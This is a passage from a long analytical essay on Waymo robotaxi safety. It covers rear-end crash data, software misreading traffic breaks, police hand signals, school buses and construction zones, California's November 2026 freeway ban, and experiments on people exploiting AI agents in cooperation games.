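In March 2026, a Waymo passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that construction had brought the car to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked abruptly and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until someone could tow it, and several drivers had to swerve around it. Understanding AI's review of recent Waymo crashes, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, repeats this account. Nobody crashed, and a Waymo spokesperson acknowledged that the event did not meet the company's standards.

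A similar stop in San Francisco ended much worse. On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo had begun testing on freeways by then, but this car was not cleared to use them. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond the entrance ramp, where the road had no shoulder.

Over two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles came down the ramp and drove round the Waymo without incident. Then the driver of a Honda SUV tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup swerved right, broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers told police their backs hurt but declined to go to hospital.

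The place where the Waymo stopped can explain a good deal about this crash, but hard braking cannot, because the car had been standing still for over two minutes. Someone joining a freeway looks over her shoulder for a gap and expects the car ahead of her to be speeding up. At 35 mph she covers 30 metres in about two seconds, so if she noticed the Waymo only at the end of the ramp, she would have that long to recognise that it was stationary and find another lane. Four drivers managed this, which suggests that the Honda's driver could have too, but none of the five would have had to if the Waymo had driven on to the next exit.

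Companies have good reason to be wary of letting a car keep moving, even when stopping is dangerous. In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ended up on top of her. The software then made the car pull over to avoid causing further danger, and the car dragged her about 20 feet.

Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have responded by making their cars less likely to move after a collision. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot at four miles per hour. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. A human driver who got out and looked would have known to stay put in San Francisco and to move in Scottsdale.

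### From a surprise to a rear-end collision

Most surprises on the road only irritate a driver for a moment. Whether one leads to a crash depends largely on how much time to react the driver behind has allowed.

Suppose Ben is following a car at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, and is 1.5 seconds behind it. That gives him a gap of about 20 metres. The car in front brakes hard until it stops, and Ben brakes equally hard once he reacts. Both cars need the same distance to stop from the moment they start braking, so Ben loses only the ground he covers before he reacts:

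13.4 × 1.5 ≈ 20 metres if he takes 1.5 seconds, and

13.4 × 2 ≈ 27 metres if he takes 2 seconds.

In the first case he stops just short of the other car. In the second he needs nearly 7 metres more than he has. If both cars brake firmly, slowing by 6 metres per second every second, he hits the other car at about √(2 × 6 × 6.7) ≈ 9 metres per second, or 20 mph.

Ben might take an extra half-second to react because he glanced at a phone, or just as easily because he saw brake lights on an empty road and took a moment to believe them. Often both would play a part. A driver who looks away for a second when the road ahead seems clear will avoid a crash if the car in front does what he expects, but may hit it if it stops for a shadow. So inattention and surprise can cause a crash together, and it may not be possible to say which of the two was responsible.

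Understanding AI's review gives some idea of how often surprise could have mattered. It covers reports that Waymo sent to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In that time, Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles, and 78 crashes involving its driverless cars injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo.

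| What the Waymo was doing | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Surprise is the least plausible cause of a crash when the Waymo was waiting at a red light or in a line of stopped cars. Drivers expect cars to stop there, and a driver who hits one was probably looking elsewhere or going too fast. Waymo reported that the vehicle that hit the line of cars was travelling at a "high rate of speed".

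Stop signs are a less clear case. A driver used to seeing people roll through them might not expect a car to stop completely, and might be even less prepared for one that starts to go and then stops again. The review counts stop signs and traffic lights together, so it is unclear how many of the 24 crashes happened this way.

The 6 crashes that happened while the Waymo was giving way are better candidates for surprise, since the driver behind may not have seen the pedestrian or may have expected the Waymo to go first. So are the 4 at pick-ups and drop-offs, especially if the Waymo stopped where drivers don't expect a taxi to stop. Some of the 13 crashes into a moving Waymo could have followed sudden braking, but some could also have happened because the driver behind wasn't watching when the Waymo slowed normally.

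Surprise could therefore have contributed to as many as 23 of the 48 crashes, plus some of those at stop signs, but there is specific evidence for far fewer. Understanding AI identifies two rear-end crashes that may have involved needless braking. In one, the Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle, which may not have existed. In the other, it started to move, stopped again and put on its hazard lights, and Waymo's report doesn't explain why. In a third possible case, in Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The review lists this crash separately because it is unclear who was at fault.

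Most of the remaining crashes had little to do with surprise. In 12, other vehicles hit a stopped Waymo from the front or side, and one SUV driver seems to have reversed into a Waymo twice on purpose. Another 12 involved a moving Waymo. In four of those, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane, which overly cautious driving by the Waymo would not explain.

A crash in Palo Alto shows how a stop can mislead someone who isn't behind the car. A Waymo turning right stopped partway through a crosswalk for a cyclist approaching from the pavement. The cyclist entered against a red light and rode into the Waymo's side. If the Waymo had kept going, it might have been out of the way in time.

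### Rear-end crashes per mile

More than half of the serious crashes in the review were rear-end collisions. This could mean that Waymo's cars are unusually likely to be hit from behind, or that other kinds of crash have become rare. To tell which, we need to compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers.

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, compared how often early self-driving test cars and human drivers were hit from behind. For the test cars, he used reports that companies had to file in California between October 2014 and March 2020. For human drivers, he used a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, so he could count minor bumps for both groups. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers.

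Part of this gap came from where the companies were testing. In business and industrial districts, the human rate was higher, at 7.6. Waymo, which then tested mainly along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, and the margins of error for these two rates overlap. Cruise had a rate of 43.6 in downtown San Francisco, where traffic was probably denser than anywhere Goodall could use for comparison.

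He then separated the crashes by whether the front car was moving. When moving, the test cars had 8.4 crashes per million miles, not significantly more than the 6.5 for human drivers in business districts. When stopped, they had 8.9, compared with 1.8 for human drivers. If hard braking were the main problem, the test cars should have done especially badly while moving. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour was to blame, the likelier cause was when and where they stopped. That fits the example of Ben looking left at the junction. However, a car that spends more of each mile stopped at junctions also gives other drivers more chances to hit it, and a rate per mile does not account for that.

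More recent figures are much better for self-driving cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They used the companies' crash reports and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

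Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. This makes sense because the software controls how closely a Waymo follows the car ahead but cannot control the car behind. A drop in total rear-end crashes is therefore weak evidence of whether Waymo's cars surprise other drivers.

Waymo's own comparison, which runs to June 2026, combines rear-end crashes in which its car was in front with those in which it was behind. Waymo reports 88 such crashes with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had over the same distance. A rear-end crash between two cars has one in front and one behind, so human drivers would have been in front in about half of the 169, or roughly 85. Waymo's cars hardly ever hit the car ahead, so they must have been in front in nearly all of their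 88. By this rough estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind in injury crashes about as often per mile as human-driven cars are.

That result is less favourable to Waymo than the 40 per cent reduction Teoh and colleagues found. The two calculations cover different years and define a crash differently. Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury, and raises the human figure to allow for crashes nobody reported, while Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report to the police. Their 40 per cent figure also rests on a small sample, because Waymo had only 64 police-reportable crashes of all kinds in driverless operation. The true difference could well lie between the two results.

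Neither result suggests that people now hit Waymo's cars from behind more often than they hit each other, but Waymo has made far less progress on these crashes than on other kinds. It reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The totals fit two explanations, since the software may already be doing almost everything possible about inattentive drivers, or odd stops may be cancelling out some of the benefit of smoother driving.

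### The overall safety record

On the evidence so far, Waymo's self-driving cars are not dangerous overall, so it matters much less that they surprise other drivers. The company calculates that, over all its driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. That is 841 fewer injury crashes, which far outweighs a few caused by unexpected braking.

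Waymo's assessment of its own cars deserves some suspicion, but the company bases its comparison on reports to the regulator and lists the ones it uses so that others can check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has no stake in Waymo's success, also found a large reduction in crashes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

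The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or texting, so a robotaxi can be much safer than the average driver and still stop where a careful, sober driver never would. The figures also cover only Waymo. Companies must report their crashes to the federal regulator but not their mileage, and IIHS notes that only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates per mile.

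### What fault and crash reports leave out

The driver behind usually takes the blame for a rear-end collision, because drivers have a duty to leave enough room to stop. This rule is reasonable for deciding who pays but a poor guide to whether the front car's behaviour contributed to the crash, since the driver behind would normally be at fault whether the front car stopped for a child or for no reason.

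In San Francisco, another car hit a Waymo in a no-stopping zone. When Understanding AI asked the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith about Waymo's responsibility in such cases, he said one could ask whether the car had stopped somewhere lawful or whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second question better reflects what other drivers expect, because people who drive in cities know that taxis stop illegally, and they watch for it.

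To find out whether a stop was surprising, an investigator would need to know what the driver behind could see, how hard the car in front braked and what its software had detected. The car's recordings contain much of this information, but the company that holds them also writes the crash report and has little incentive to describe its own car's behaviour as odd. Waymo's reports are detailed enough for Understanding AI to raise questions about some of the stops, while Tesla redacts almost everything important from its reports.

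Independent analysis doesn't fully avoid this problem. Teoh and colleagues sorted crashes by reading the same company-written accounts and relied on mileage figures from Waymo. They also warn that reading each account by hand will become impractical as the fleets grow. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The comparisons leave out some surprises. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes also exclude untouched vehicles. This is fair to both sides, but it omits the pickup that fell from US 101. Waymo's human benchmark also covers ordinary streets but not freeways. The drivers who swerved round the car on the Miami on-ramp don't appear because none of them hit anything, and the hundred Apollo Go cars that stopped in Wuhan's roads would not add to a count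 of injuries.

Crash statistics are good evidence about harm, but they don't reliably show how often self-driving cars surprise people. A car could confuse the people around it every day without anyone getting hurt, as long as they stayed alert enough to compensate.

### Whether drivers will get used to them

Other drivers might solve part of the problem themselves. Someone who passes several Waymos on her way to work could learn to leave them more room and to wait until they move before moving herself. It is hard to tell from crash rates whether this is happening. Goodall found no clear trend in rear-end crashes per mile during the years he studied, but the companies kept changing their software and where they tested, which could have hidden any learning by other drivers. A proper test would compare how the same people drive behind human-driven and self-driving cars, and repeat the comparison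 after months of practice.

Simulation is a poor way to study how human drivers adapt to self-driving cars. Rahmani and colleagues point out that popular traffic simulators usually control the surrounding cars with simple rules or replay the recorded paths of real ones. Replayed cars follow the same paths whatever the self-driving car does, so the simulation cannot show drivers being surprised by it or getting used to it. Cars controlled by simple rules can respond to the self-driving car, but they respond the same way on the hundredth encounter as on the first.

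Learning will also be harder if each company's cars behave differently. A driver who has worked out how long a Waymo waits at a four-way stop may be wrong about a Zoox. Herger (2026) argues in *First Robotaxi Triell* that the companies' own software has a similar problem, because developers trained it to deal with human drivers and it now meets other makers' cars, which are erratic in ways that people are not. His blog post links to a video of a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing off. He doesn't say where it happened or what caused it, so it is only an anecdote. But two automated planners can leave each other stuck, as the two automated cars at the narrowing did, and a third maker's car adds another set of behaviors to predict.

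## When self-driving cars misread human signals and customs

A robotaxi's software can misjudge what a person wants it to do, just as a person can misjudge how long the robotaxi will wait at a junction. Mistakes by the software led to California's freeway ban of November 2026.

### How Waymo lost the freeways

On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo came up behind highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to slow traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. The Waymo tried to get past them. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way there too. Kelety reports that a video of the attempt spread widely on social media.

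Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits, barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV's spokesman said it acted because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and had kept doing so after restrictions and fixes earlier in the year. He said the traffic break had contributed to the order. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets the same day.

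On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo owns all the cars and can send out new software, so nobody has to bring one in. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had finished updating the cars' response to hand signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

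### What a weaving patrol car means

Suppose Anna is on a Californian freeway when a patrol car pulls in ahead of her with its lights flashing, slows down and starts weaving across all the lanes. Flashing lights usually mean that an officer wants to get past, but this one is already in front and slowing down, so he isn't chasing anyone. If he wanted to stop a particular driver, he would be behind that car. The only obvious reason to cross every lane is to keep everyone behind him. Anna can therefore tell that the lane he has just left is closed to her, even though it is empty and has no signs or cones.

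A driver doesn't need to know why a police officer is swerving ahead of her with his lights on. Officers do this, in what is called a traffic break, to clear debris, protect people working on the road or slow traffic before it reaches a crash, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California, and the first one he met confused him. He still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars, because an officer swerving with his lights on probably didn't want to be passed.

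The same lights can mean "let me past" or "don't pass me", much as the token in Chater's laboratory game could mean "open this box" or "leave it alone". Virtual bargaining easily gives the right answer here, because if Anna and the officer could talk, he would ask her to stay back and she would agree.

A planner that treated the patrol cars as ordinary traffic could easily decide to overtake them, since it would detect slow vehicles moving erratically and a free lane beside them. That may be what happened on Interstate 280, but the public evidence is mainly a video, which can't show how the software classified the patrol cars. In its statement to CBS News for *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo discussed the construction zones on US 101 but not the traffic break.

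Hogan slightly overstates the case in thinking that no set of rules covers a situation like this. Editions of California's driver handbook have described traffic breaks and told drivers not to pass the patrol vehicle. A general ban on overtaking along the shoulder would also have ruled out part of what the Waymo did. But Hogan behaved correctly without knowing of any rule, and presumably most visitors from other states do too.

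A developer who has seen the video could add a rule about weaving patrol cars, but someone has to think of each case beforehand and describe it broadly enough. Waymo's June 2026 software update improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The update would not cover patrol cars weaving along an open freeway.

### An order from an officer who is out of sight

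The recall over hand signals follows a crash on 8 May 2026. Officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and one signalled a Waymo to stop, which it did. Cross traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

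Waymo had already reported what is probably the same crash to the regulator. The website Platform Aeronaut reproduces that account as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). According to the report, the collision happened at 8 mph in Austin, Texas, with no reported injuries, but both cars had to be towed. The Waymo stopped, then went once the cross traffic had cleared, and the other car entered because an officer directed it to. The report doesn't mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stay where it was, so the crash looks like a misjudged gap.

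A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop lasts until he withdraws it, even if a passing lorry hides him from view. The driver he waves through relies on this, since she enters the junction without checking whether each stopped car will stay stopped. The arrangement fails if a self-driving car treats the order as expired when it loses sight of the officer.

Waymo's cars can recognise an officer in the road. Another report copied by Platform Aeronaut describes a Waymo in Los Angeles in January 2026 that was approaching a green light and slowed to give way to a uniformed officer directing traffic. The failure in May therefore seems to have been less about identifying the officer than about determining what his signal still required after he was hidden.

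Hogan raises the harder problem of what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. People usually decide from context. They would probably obey a builder in a reflective jacket beside a broken water main, and ignore a teenager doing it for fun. If the software obeyed only people in uniform, the car would get stuck at the water main, but letting it obey anyone would make it easy to abuse.

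### Cones and closed ramps

Waymo's cars have also driven past less subtle signals, the signs and cones that close off construction zones. Waymo described the first incidents in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made some changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction.

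Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that he remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo says the incursions may have happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, it might have detected the cones and still driven between them. Cones are far enough apart for a car to fit through, but drivers treat a row of them as a barrier, and the lives of the people working behind it depend on drivers doing so.

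In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be inside one. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The results were disappointing. The filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and Waymo reported 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The company may have counted them differently the second time, and it was offering freeway rides in more places by then, so the rate per mile could have fallen substantially. But people behind the cones would not notice a lower rate per mile if the number of incidents stayed about the same.

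The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three cars together near Burlingame. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place until someone intervenes. A confusing layout can fool several human drivers too, but their eyesight, habits and experience differ, so some will hesitate.

### Making way for a parked school bus

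American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the error to a feature meant to make the cars considerate.

Waymo designed its software to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles, much as a courteous driver would. In August 2025 it released a version with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus, as the law required, could wrongly classify itself as holding the bus up. This mistaken prediction could then lead it to break the law by moving off to clear the way.

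Any driver who knows what the stop arm is for can see that the bus driver isn't trying to go anywhere. Even without the law, other drivers could work this out, because a bus driver who has just let children off wants everyone else to stay still. Waymo's engineers had written down both the duty to stop and the duty not to obstruct, but the software could not infer the bus driver's purpose reliably enough to tell which duty applied.

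By mid-November Waymo had sent all the affected cars a fix that stopped this feature from overriding the duty to stay stopped. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened afterwards, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

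At least one of the later incidents apparently began with a human error. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, describes a Waymo that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Human interpretation doesn't help much if the person sees the scene only briefly through the car's cameras.

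### Junctions without working lights

In December 2025, a fire cut power to part of San Francisco, and traffic lights there went dark. Waymo cars stalled at intersections, blocking streets. HeadTopics reports that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, and that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand after Waymo shut down its service.

California's written rule is to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. Waymo said at the time of the power cut that its software followed this rule and had taken cars through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many cars did this at once that the answers came late.

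The rule works well when a car arrives every half-minute. On a busy street with four queues, nobody can remember who reached the line first, so drivers improvise. They may alternate between the two streets, follow the car in front through, or wave at each other. A driver who waits to be certain whose turn it is will wait a very long time. The power cut therefore tested how well the cars handled these customs as well as Waymo's staffing, although the published details don't show how many cars stalled for either reason.

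### Which failures involve shared expectations

Nearly all these incidents broke somebody's expectations, since construction workers expect cars to stay out of work zones and parents expect them to stop for the school bus. But a broken expectation doesn't by itself show that the software lacked an understanding that people share. A driver who misses a sign in heavy rain still knows what the sign means. An incident shows that lack only if it happened because the software misread other people's signals or purposes.

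| Incident | Likeliest failure | Did the car misread people? |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Perception | No |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Perception, or the wrong priority for a written rule | Probably not |
| US 101, November 2026 | Not yet public | Unclear |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A written rule that a wrong prediction overrode | Yes, in part |
| Dark lights, December 2025 | Unwritten turn-taking, and slow remote help | Partly |
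| Hidden officer, May 2026 | Unwritten understanding of how long an order lasts | Yes |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Custom that drivers can infer on the spot | Yes |

The sorting is rough, partly because it depends on Waymo's own explanations, but it still affects how to interpret the November ban. The DMV based its finding of an imminent hazard on construction zones, not on the traffic break, which made a more striking video and is a much better example of missing social understanding. In construction zones, the likelier faults are in detecting a closure and giving it enough weight. Engineers could in principle fix those faults without teaching a car what police officers or bus drivers want.

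There are few clear cases of self-driving cars misreading a custom, and only one is known to have caused a collision, at 8 mph. These failures may still be harder to eliminate than mistakes with cones, because a company can collect thousands of examples of cones, while police and stranded drivers improvise arrangements that are each a little different. In every case, the car needed to know what someone was asking it to do, which takes the thin kind of shared understanding rather than a delicate judgement about fairness.

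### The restrictions at the end of November

In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson calls the two November recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company moves into more complex driving. Waymo also stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Both points are fair, but the DMV was concerned about what might happen if a car encountered a road crew at high speed.

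As of 30 November 2026, California's ban was still in force and Waymo's freeway rides elsewhere were still on hold. Its robotaxis still served ordinary streets, and the company was testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Rivers reports that Waymo had no final remedy for closed lanes, so its robotaxis were staying off freeways.

The ban has no end date. CBS News reports that before it is lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo can test its software against many layouts of cones, but it is much less clear what evidence would show that a car will respond sensibly to a police manoeuvre its developers have never seen.

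## How people treat and judge a car with no driver

A self-driving car that could interpret every cone and hand signal would still need other people to let it take its turn. Suppose the car in Anna's place has waited at the narrowing while four cars came through, and Ben is driving the fifth. He might well stop if Anna were at the wheel. With nobody there, he may feel that he owes the car nothing, and he may also be sure that it will stay put if he keeps going. Either thought could lead him to push through, but testing them requires different evidence, because the first concerns Ben's conscience and the second concerns how the car behaves.

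### When going first is the best reply

In a game of chicken, a driver's best choice depends on how sure he is that the other driver will wait. At the narrowing, a driver lost 1,000 in a crash, 10 if both waited, 4 if only he waited and nothing if only he went. If the other car waits with probability *q*, Ben can expect to lose

1000(1 − *q*) if he goes, and

10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q* if he waits.

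Going is better when *q* is above 996/1006, or about 99 per cent. Few strangers are that predictable, since any of them might be angry, drunk or looking at a phone. But if everyone knows that a self-driving car always gives way, Ben should go first every time, and so should the driver behind him. Ben needs less certainty if he expects a collision to be minor. If he would lose only 50 in a crash, he should go whenever he thinks the other car is more than 82 per cent likely to wait.

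Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies this argument to pedestrians. He writes that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be inattentive or drunk. Self-driving cars remove the fear of such a driver. Millard-Ball imagines a city in 2050 where people cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets and the cars barely move. Cyclists can also ride safely in the middle of the lane.

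He also expects self-driving cars to cut in on each other, since the other car is certain to brake. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving busy streets over to pedestrians and moving drop-offs to the edge of the district.

This prediction comes from a model and applies only to a city where nearly all the cars drive themselves. While most cars still have human drivers, a pedestrian who steps out has to be sure that every car in every lane will stop. Millard-Ball's prediction also applies only if the car has room to brake. At 30 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and then brakes firmly needs about 22 metres to stop, so it will hit someone who steps out 10 metres ahead, however cautious its software is. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company said the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph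 before the collision, according to the Understanding AI review.

Drivers who cut in front of a robotaxi don't face the same risks as pedestrians. A driver's car protects her, so she may accept a chance of collision that a pedestrian would not. But the robotaxi's cameras can record her number plate. She also has to consider the human drivers behind the robotaxi, who may not stop as reliably as it does.

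### Cooperation games with people and machines

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, studied whether people feel less obliged to cooperate with a machine. They ran nine online experiments with just under 2,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played games for small sums of money against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. The agent cooperated about as often as people did in the same game, and in the main experiments the researchers told participants it was being developed to reason similarly to humans.

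One of the games was chicken, which 204 people played. If both players held back, each got 70 points. If only one held back, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither did, both got nothing. Participants held back 69 per cent of the time with a human partner and 56 per cent with the AI agent, although they expected about the same cooperation from each.

A purely selfish player should push ahead if the other player is more than 40 per cent likely to hold back. Human partners held back 69 per cent of the time, so a player who held back gave up about 15 points on average, or 29 cents. Most people were willing to give up that much to be decent to a stranger, and somewhat fewer were willing to do so for a machine.

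In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so they don't have to guess what the other party will do. Three-quarters of second players shared the points with a human, but only a third shared them with the AI agent.

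The table shows how often people cooperated, with the results of a later experiment in Japan.

| Game | Human partner, 2021 study | AI partner, 2021 study | Human partner, Japan | AI partner, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| Reciprocity, last choice | 43% | 22% | – | – |

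The stag hunt helps to explain the other results. In this game, a player who expects cooperation earns the most by cooperating, but could earn more than the other player by not cooperating and accepting a smaller sum. If people simply wanted to beat machines, they should have chosen the smaller sum more often with the AI agent than with a person, but there was no significant difference. People took advantage of the AI agent mainly when they stood to gain. In the Reciprocity game, where a partner could take a risk purely to be kind, people who exploited a kind AI agent felt much less guilty than those who exploited a kind person.

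The game of Chicken is the closest to driving, but its result is the least reliable. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for a drop in cooperation. A two-sided test of the same data would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. When they repeated the game with new descriptions of the AI agent, more people cooperated with it than before. The researchers attribute this partly to less exploitation and partly to people being generally more cautious and cooperative during the COVID-19 pandemic. The result from the Trust game held up when they repeated it.

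Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier study. Japanese second players shared with the AI agent 56 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the Americans. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited the AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans who did the same rated theirs at 0.7.

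The researchers' conclusion that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan is a little too strong. Japanese second players shared with the AI agent 10 percentage points less often than with a person, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference. There is much better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in America. The Japanese participants did not play the game of chicken, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two countries would differ when two cars meet where the road narrows.

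### What the games can show about driving

Participants in the experiments had roughly the same expectations of the AI agent as of a person. They did not think it was more likely to cooperate, and it was not. The results therefore support the idea that people feel less obliged to a machine, but they do not test what happens when everyone knows that a car will always yield. On the road, people could feel less obliged to the car and also know that it will yield, and they could then exploit it more than participants exploited the AI agent in the laboratory.

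Karpus and colleagues offer some explanations that fit driving well. People may cooperate partly to avoid guilt or angry looks, and a self-driving car can't give anyone an angry look. People may also see cooperation as a mutual sacrifice, and a machine that merely follows its programming doesn't seem to give up anything it wanted. In terms of virtual bargaining, Ben may find it hard to imagine an agreement with a car that he thinks wants nothing.

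A robotaxi often carries a passenger who wants to get home, and other drivers may be waiting behind it. The researchers acknowledge that people might behave differently when an AI agent's payoff matters to a particular person. In some of their repeat experiments, participants still exploited the agent in the Trust game when its earnings went to an institution. That is closer to inconveniencing Waymo as a company than to delaying a passenger in one of its cars.

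The laboratory setting also leaves out things that usually determine the outcome of an encounter on the road, such as speed, one car being slightly ahead and the danger of a crash. Participants chose between symbols on a screen, with no car behind them, and met each partner only once.

A driver in San Francisco may meet Waymo's cars several times a day. Each car is new to her, but they all run the same software, so she is in effect playing a repeated game with one partner. *Cooperating with machines* describes an algorithm that established cooperative relationships with people in repeated games. Karpus and colleagues are less optimistic, citing evidence that cooperation collapses once people know their partner is a machine. That matters for robotaxis because people can see that no one is driving.

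### Cutting in, attacks and nobody to complain to

People have attacked robotaxis. In Chandler, Arizona, they threw rocks at Waymo's test cars and slashed tyres in the late 2010s. Protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and a crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025.

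These attacks are weak evidence of whether an ordinary driver will let a robotaxi merge, because many of the people with the cones objected to the companies using public streets at all. Lorente and colleagues distinguish competition, in which people pursue goals that interfere with each other, from confrontation, in which the conflict becomes a dispute. They point out that a self-driving car can assist its passenger while competing with a taxi driver for his livelihood. Someone who resents robotaxis for that reason would not necessarily resent them less if they drove more considerately at junctions. Placing the cones did exploit the cars' caution, though, since a human driver would have got out and removed them.

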